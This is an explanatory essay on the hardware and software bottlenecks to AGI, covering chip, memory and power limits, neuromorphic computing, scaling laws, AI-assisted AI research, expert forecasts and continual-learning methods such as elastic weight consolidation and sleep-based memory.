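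Factories have struggled to make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use in stacks placed next to the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls this memory perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply that year, and over 90 per cent of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They used only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The industry was therefore shorter of ways to store and move data than of dies for arithmetic. Monthly packaging capacity did grow nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

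The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the total computing capacity of such chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Nearly all the leading chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Designers have also made chips faster by cutting the numbers they work with from 32 bits to 8 or 4, roughly doubling the speed with each halving, but little room remains for further cuts.

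Electric power may be harder to expand than chip production. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data-centre figures are estimates of the most the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would pass 4,000 megawatts in mid-2028. But the largest site Epoch AI is tracking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 megawatts that year, so growth will slow unless companies expand their plans.

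The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much per watt as the company's A100 of 2020. An H100 at full power still uses 35 times as much electricity as a brain. If both perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the efficiency of chips would have to double about five times to match the brain's. At the rate of improvement from the A100 to the B200, that would take about 13 years.

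Forecasts for 2030 assume that most of these limits will continue to be overcome. According to Modern Power Systems, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that training a leading model could require more than 4 gigawatts by then. They also forecast that AI's total power capacity in the United States will rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50. EPRI considers gigawatt-scale training runs likely by 2028 but is less certain about later years, according to S&P Global, because new power stations and transmission lines take time to build. Epoch AI also warns that the growth its trends imply may not be feasible.

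If the trends do hold, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much computation as the largest when the report was written, and will require hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that chip production would allow training runs of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. A run in the middle of that range would match the computation of even a brain that ran at 10²¹ FLOP/s for 30 years.

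These limits restrict the size of training runs and how many people can use the result. They would be much less of an obstacle to running one human-level system, if somebody knew how to build it. In February 2025 the Colossus 1 data centre had the computing capacity of 200,000 H100s. If it also had as much memory as that many H100s, it could have held 160 systems of 1,250 chips each.

### Chips that work more like brains

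In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, and data travels between them constantly. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. The brain avoids much of this traffic because a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to passing signals. Engineers have copied the brain in two ways, and some chips use both.

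Neuromorphic chips, which Carver Mead named in the 1980s, imitate the brain's spikes. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of the signals it receives and fires only when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. Signals of 0.4 and 0.3 bring the total to 0.7, so the neuron doesn't fire. If a signal of 0.5 arrives before the total has faded, the neuron fires and resets. Neurons that receive no signals do almost no work, which saves energy when most of the network is quiet.

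In-memory computing does calculations where the weights are stored. In the analogue version, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the device multiplies two numbers without moving the weight. The currents from many devices add up on a shared wire. For example, 0.2 volts across 30 microsiemens gives 6 microamps, 0.1 volts across 50 microsiemens gives 5 microamps, and the wire carries 11 microamps. Running a neural network consists largely of such multiplications and additions. But analogue devices are noisy and their conductances drift. The chip also has to convert its results into digital numbers, which uses some of the energy saved.

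These chips have run real models, though small ones:

- In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analogue chips. It was nearly as accurate as the digital version.
- In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of its digital NorthPole chips, which keep the weights beside the arithmetic circuits. It produced each word or piece of a word in under a millisecond, and was 72.7 times more energy-efficient than the graphics chip that came closest to it in speed.
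- In 2025 Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2. Their preliminary results showed up to three times the speed of conventional language models on a small graphics chip, for half the energy.

NorthPole's result depends on fitting the whole model into memory on the chips. Each chip has only 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion weights, at half a byte each, would need more than 2,000 chips.

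Hardware that imitates the brain's design is not necessarily as efficient as the brain. Hala Point, which Intel built in 2024 from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts, more than twice the power of the 1,250 H100s that could store the same number of synaptic strengths. This comparison slightly favors the H100s, because Hala Point also stores the wiring between its neurons.

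### Does AGI need them?

Nobody has shown that any ability requires a brain-like chip. A conventional computer can simulate a neuromorphic chip, given enough memory and time, so a new kind of chip can make a computation faster or more efficient but cannot do anything that an ordinary computer couldn't. Roger Penrose would disagree, since he thinks the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Even if he were right, the neuromorphic chip Loihi would not help, because it is also a digital computer.

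It is also unclear whether hardware is the reason today's systems lack certain abilities. GPT-5 cannot store new memories in its weights, but the chips it runs on can change weights, as they do throughout training. Neuromorphic chips may make small, continual changes more efficiently, since some can adjust each synapse locally, but how a system should choose those changes is a software question.

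Designers of conventional chips can also adopt some of the brain's advantages one at a time. High-bandwidth memory already sits close to the processor, and many language models now use only some of their weights for each word. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its processors. But the more specialised chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi line draw 10 to 60 per cent more power when idle than those of Nvidia and AMD, so operators have to keep them busy to benefit from their efficiency.

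However, the success of conventional chips is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the machines researchers already have. Graphics chips are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so researchers have spent years improving networks that do little else. A spiking network that learned better than any of these might have gone unnoticed because it ran too slowly on the available chips. That possibility is a reason to keep funding neuromorphic research, but it isn't evidence that AGI requires neuromorphic hardware.

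Brain-like chips would matter most in a machine that carries its own power. A one-kilowatt-hour battery would run an H100 for less than an hour and a half, but could supply a brain's 20 watts for 50 hours. A robot can leave the heavy computing to a distant data centre, but only while it has a reliable connection.

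## How far can larger versions of present software go?

If today's chips are fast enough for human-level cognition, the missing piece is probably software. The simplest approach would be to build bigger versions of today's language models. Engineers can predict quite accurately how much better a bigger model will be at guessing the next word, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do.

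### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used. The best-known one comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

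- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For a single token, it is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is certain. The fitted value was 1.69.
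- A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the loss due to limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the weights and ten times the text, which takes about 100 times as much computation, it gives:

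L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The model's typical probability for the right token therefore rises from about 14 per cent to 16 per cent. A perfect predictor would reach 18 per cent.

Developers had followed a 2020 scaling law from OpenAI, which implied that extra computation should go mostly into larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computation as Gopher with a quarter of the weights, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight.

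However, their fitted values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots on a published graph and repeated the fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which are consistent with a ratio of 20. With these values, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the tenfold version. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore reduces the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12, and leaves less room for further improvement.

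*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice depends little on details of the method. The formula is less reliable far outside the range of the original experiments. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), its errors there were about six times as large as those of a revised formula, though the two did about equally well with fuller data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then cost less.

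### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over every token, so it can barely change when a model learns something new. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1 per cent to giving it 90 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, and its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. A drop of 0.12 in the average could come from hundreds of such abilities, or entirely from slightly better guesses about names and punctuation.

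Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task 60 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

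Averages over many tests are easier to predict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By its figures, ten times as much training computation goes with about 15 more points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. But an average can hide a missing ability. GPT-5 was far better overall than GPT-4 and still scored zero for storing new memories.

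Even small language models predict text better than people do, but nobody considers this evidence of human-level cognition. Lowering a model's prediction error (its loss) is useful to developers because new abilities tend to come with it, but there is no formula for predicting which ones.

### What developers have added

The leading systems of 2026 are more than larger versions of Chinchilla. Developers have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, all of which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

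One common form of reinforcement learning has a model attempt a problem several times, then rewards or penalises each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

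In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training alone had raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent, with no further training. Extra computation can thus improve a finished model's answers by letting it make more attempts or reason at greater length, writing down intermediate results and building on them.

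Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when both were given enough attempts, models without it could solve at least as many problems as models with it. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The leading systems of 2026 have probably had far more of it than the models in that study, so the finding may not apply to them. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula for the method behind much of the recent progress.

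Tools help in a different way. A model that can run code can test whether its program works and correct the mistakes. An agent is a model that keeps working this way through a harness, often for hours, with little or no supervision.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the horizon was about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled about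 every four. If that continues, models in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

The test has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models well. METR (2026) reports that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. It added longer ones in January 2026, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper bound of over 12 hours, 2.3 times as high. The measured speed of the trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

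A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing during each hour's worth of a task. On that assumption, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about 4 hours at 80 per cent and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. The horizons are strong evidence of progress at well-defined software work, but much weaker evidence of progress at work such as running a hospital ward for a month, where the goals conflict and nobody can score the result automatically.

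### More from the same computation

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this. If it triples, a training run needs a third as much computation to reach a given level. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates by Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill, Hans Gundlach and their colleagues, which differ widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
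| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach (2025) | learning to predict text, small models | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Gundlach (2025) | learning to predict text, largest models | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Ho (2024) | learning to predict text | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Whitfill (2025) | all stages of training | 3.5-fold | 43-fold |
| Ho (2026) | all stages of training | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

People disagree partly over what to count and partly because companies have published little data on their training runs since 2024.

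The difference between small and large models matters for the claim that AGI needs advances in hardware and software together. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm helps only a developer with enough computation to use it. If computing power stopped growing in that case, better algorithms would soon stop helping too. But the difference may instead have arisen because developers have been building ever larger models and have had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

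### Running out of text

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the low end of what Epoch AI thinks chip production could allow by 2030, would need nearly 600 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per weight. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

One response is to train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, after which repetition helps less and less. But repetition adds little to the estimate of 300 trillion, which already allows for it.

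Better text might also help. A 2024 study that Besiroglu and colleagues cite found that models need fewer tokens per weight when the text is of higher quality. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress has been improvement in data, including better filtering. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering brings only a one-time improvement. Ho and colleagues are more optimistic. They think most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage need not stop models from improving.

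Developers can also create practice material. A program can generate any number of programming exercises and check the answers, and models can help design the exercises. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of such material could grow much more easily than the supply of human writing. This approach should work well for mathematics and software, but it is less promising for skills such as calming an angry customer, because a program cannot easily check whether an attempt succeeded.

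A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. Software with a child's sample efficiency, meaning software that learned as much from as little data, would already have more than enough text. The shortage of text is a problem for the present way of learning, and a better way may be one of the ideas that developers still lack.

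### AI research done by AI

The missing ideas might come from models instead of human researchers, if a model could design a better model, which could then design an even better one. This is called recursive self-improvement, although METR (2026) points out that some people use the term for any help a model gives in improving models, while others use it only for a process that needs no people.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos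 Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's figures measure use more than results. In July it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently finds the models worth paying for, but the spending doesn't show how much faster its research has become.

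Models are best at improving something when the goal is fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Gains like this may not carry over to a whole research programme. If half of a job runs 52 times as fast and the other half cannot be improved, the whole job runs less than twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard that quickly pick the low-hanging fruit.

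The evidence that models can choose well what to try next is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a human researcher had made a poor choice of next step, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human's next step was a good one, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

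In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

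Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less than it seems. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect faster progress along the present path, but little reason to expect AGI if AGI depends on one of the rare ideas. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall until someone replaces the transformer, but considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has yet levelled off.

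Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms, but each improvement makes the next harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this process could already sustain itself. By their rough estimate, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

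The estimate of the actual effect takes Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value. The index had risen 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, so the gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, an initial 10 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 5.5 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on until the effect died away. Above the threshold of 15 per cent per point, each round would be larger than the last.

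On these figures, the loop was therefore not self-sustaining, and it may have been weaker still, because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each percentage point has been growing. In a note about the paper, METR calls the calculation very loose and says that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the pace of progress is not enough to tell whether a self-amplifying loop exists, because progress can be rapid without one and a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. It also finds that companies could form a loop together by sharing improvements, even if none of them had one alone.

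A self-sustaining loop could still fall short of AGI. The models might keep getting better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where success is easy to check, but improve much more slowly at everything else. A shortage of chips could also hold back even very capable AI researchers, since experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps changing its weights while people use it. Such an algorithm would give AI an ability today's systems lack, perhaps without anyone having a theory of cognition.

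### What experts expect

In a 2025 survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AAAI (2025), the leading American society for AI research, surveyed 475 people, 67 per cent of them in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Those who doubted scaling could still expect AGI soon from a new idea, as Demis Hassabis does. The survey came before most of the progress in reasoning and agents, and people may disagree about whether those count as existing approaches.

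Forecast dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects how people answer surveys more than it reflects the prospects for AI.

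The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute has said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

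Two founders of DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was a 50 per cent chance of it by the end of the decade, and in December 2025 Shane Legg gave the same odds for 2028. Both work for a company that is trying to build it. Their forecasts are compatible because Legg's is for what he calls minimal AGI, a less demanding standard that a system could meet years before it met Hassabis's.

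## What would it take for a system to keep learning and remembering?

Demis Hassabis counts continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI may still need. A system with this ability would keep learning from experience after deployment and retain what it learned, without losing what it already knew. For example, a new bookkeeper who finds out in her first week that one supplier always invoices twice still knows it a year later. A language model in the same job would lose that fact at the end of the session because its weights stay fixed, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories.

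*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, the condition Henry Molaison had after his operation. The model has an immediate present, which is whatever fits in the context window, and a distant past, which ended when its training stopped, but nothing passes from the first into the second.

A company could keep training its model after release, but all its customers normally share one set of weights, so anything false that one customer taught the model could turn up in everyone's answers. Training on new material also tends to destroy old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

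### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results.

1. In task A the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 1. Training sets w₁ to 1. The second input is 0, so w₂ makes no difference and stays at 0.
2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 3. The network answers 1, which is 2 too low.
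3. Training raises both weights by the same amount, because both had the same influence on the answer. They reach 2 and 1, and the network now answers 3.
4. When it gets task A again, the network answers 2 instead of 1.

During step 3, the training program measured only the error on task B, so nothing prevented it from changing w₁. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 2 would have solved both tasks. In a language model, most weights contribute to many tasks, so training on a new one can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it.

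Training on both tasks together avoids the problem, and this is how developers teach a model many things to begin with. To add something later, they can replay old data alongside the new, but the store of old data has to grow as the model learns more. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a modern model goes through several rounds of training, which makes it harder to decide what to replay.

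### Elastic weight consolidation

The classic remedy comes from DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took the idea from evidence that a mouse's brain stabilises some of the synapses that a new skill has strengthened. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, the training program minimises:

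L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)², over every weight i

- θ is the whole set of weights, and θᵢ is one of them.
- L_B(θ) is the error on task B.
- θᴬᵢ is the value that weight i had at the end of training on task A.
- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. It comes from a statistic called the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the network's answers.
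- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. In the two-weight network, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0, so only changes to w₁ are penalized. Training therefore ends with w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 2, which solves both tasks. If the springs were equally stiff, with both F values at 1, λ at 2 and the loss on B equal to half the squared error, training would end with w₁ at 1.5 and w₂ at 0.5. The network would then answer 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B, both wrong.

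Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Ordinary training lost the old tasks, and equal springs left too little freedom to learn new ones. EWC did well on both old and new tasks. They also trained a program on sets of ten Atari games, one game after another, and scored it from 0 to 1 on each game, with 1 meaning human-level play. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1 out of 10. With EWC, the program learned to play several of the games.

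Ten years later, EWC has not solved the problem. It calculates how important each weight is whenever the task changes, but an office assistant's day doesn't divide into labelled tasks. The Atari program needed an extra component to recognise which game it was playing, and EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames, or more than 90 hours of play at normal speed. The F values also treat each weight separately and are accurate only near the old solution.

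The constraints that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) places on a network's weights also accumulate, leaving less and less of the network free to change. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but the network learns new tasks slightly less well. Behrouz and colleagues regard some forgetting as a natural consequence of fitting ever more knowledge into a network of limited size.

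### Where a system can keep what it learns

Current approaches differ mainly in where they put new information and how long it lasts there.

| Approach | Contents | Place | Time of writing | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long context window | the full text | temporary data used by the model | as the model reads | vanishes after the session |
| Notes and retrieval | documents, summaries, past answers | files outside the model | whenever the system saves something | the search can miss the right note |
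| Small weight updates | changes to a few weights | the model or an add-on to it | in a short training run | gentle updates teach little, and strong ones cause forgetting |
| Test-time training | changes made for one task | usually a temporary add-on | just before the answer | slow, and usually thrown away |
| Memory at several speeds | a compressed trace of what the model has read | blocks of weights inside the model | at a different interval for each block | loses exact details |

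A longer context window postpones the problem. Behrouz and colleagues reported tests in which models had to answer questions about facts scattered through long, irrelevant text. GPT-4 and other large models failed once the text reached about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The leading models of 2026 are much newer and can probably handle longer texts, but an agent that reads a million tokens a day would read about 250 million in a working year.

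**Notes and retrieval.** A harness can save notes and search them later. The search program typically turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the current question, and copies the closest matches into the context window. A simpler version stores whole answers for reuse. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), a system found a usable stored response for 47.7 per cent of 310 prompts. Reusing answers saves computation but doesn't make the model any better at producing them.

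Notes also go out of date. If the supplier stops invoicing twice, the system has to correct that note and any forecast based on it. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often revise their conclusions inconsistently when they receive new information.

**Small weight updates.** A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose output the model adds to its own. Lin and colleagues tried something more selective. They gave a model with 1.3 billion weights a memory of a million slots, of which it reads only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, their program changes only the slots that this fact uses heavily and other text uses rarely. Each slot gets a score:

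score = share of the reads for this fact × ln((1,000 + 1) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of batches of ordinary text, out of 1,000, that also used the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1 per cent of the reads. If every batch used the first slot, its score is 0.01 × ln(1) = 0, and it probably holds something general, such as grammar. If only nine batches used the second, its score is 0.01 × ln(100.1), or about 0.046, so the program is more likely to change it.

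Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 64 paraphrases of each, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by 11 per cent with the selective method. The model learned at least as much about the new facts with the selective method as with the other two.

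A later test was less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. The model improved by 2.5 percentage points and forgot very little. LoRA and ordinary training brought larger improvements but more forgetting. The selective method reduces forgetting but may also reduce how much the model learns.

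In **test-time training**, a program trains the model on the task it has been given. For one of Chollet's grid puzzles, the program can rotate and recolour the solved examples to make more, use them to train a temporary add-on to the model, and then answer. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Need Sleep* that this raised a small model's success rate from 0 to 10 per cent. Their own method reached 80 per cent, but on only eight puzzles, chosen after they had excluded any that the model could not solve under standard conditions.

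### Memory that changes at several speeds

Titans, a Google design, contains a small network that changes its own weights as it reads, with larger changes when the text is surprising. *Nested Learning* extends this to a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If three blocks update every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, then over a text of 50,000 tokens they change 100 times, 10 times and once. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slowest keeps what it has learned longer.

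Behrouz and colleagues built a system on this principle, called Hope, and gave it material on two languages it had not seen in training: Manchu and Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in New Guinea speak. An ordinary model that relied on its context window could translate each language when given material on that language alone. When it was given the two languages one after the other, its performance fell almost to the level it had without the material. The performance of Hope with three extra levels of memory fell very little.

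However, compression makes exact details harder to retrieve. In another test, the models had to find a long random identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Hope succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time and Titans 21.2 per cent, compared with 40.8 per cent for an ordinary transformer, which keeps every token available. A version of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism did about as well as the transformer. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general.

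The 2026 successor adds a period of "sleep", in which the model receives little or no new input. The program first activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. The model then writes practice material about its new knowledge, which the paper calls dreaming, and trains on it. To test this, Behrouz and colleagues let a model learn from short passages and asked questions about them once the passages were gone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

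| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep with two levels of memory | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the practice material. Without it, the score after 200 passages was 10 points lower, whereas going from two levels of memory to four added only 1.9 points. Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong.

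EWC and Sleep both borrow only loose analogies from neuroscience, so they give little support to the claim that AGI needs an advance in the theory of cognition. The practice material helped most, and SEAL had already produced most of that benefit without a theory of sleep.

### Children and language models

Lasting memory would be of limited use to a system that needed thousands of examples to learn each new thing. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Meta's Llama models were trained on about 10 trillion words, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025). Even at a million words a month, a child would need more than 800,000 years to hear that many.

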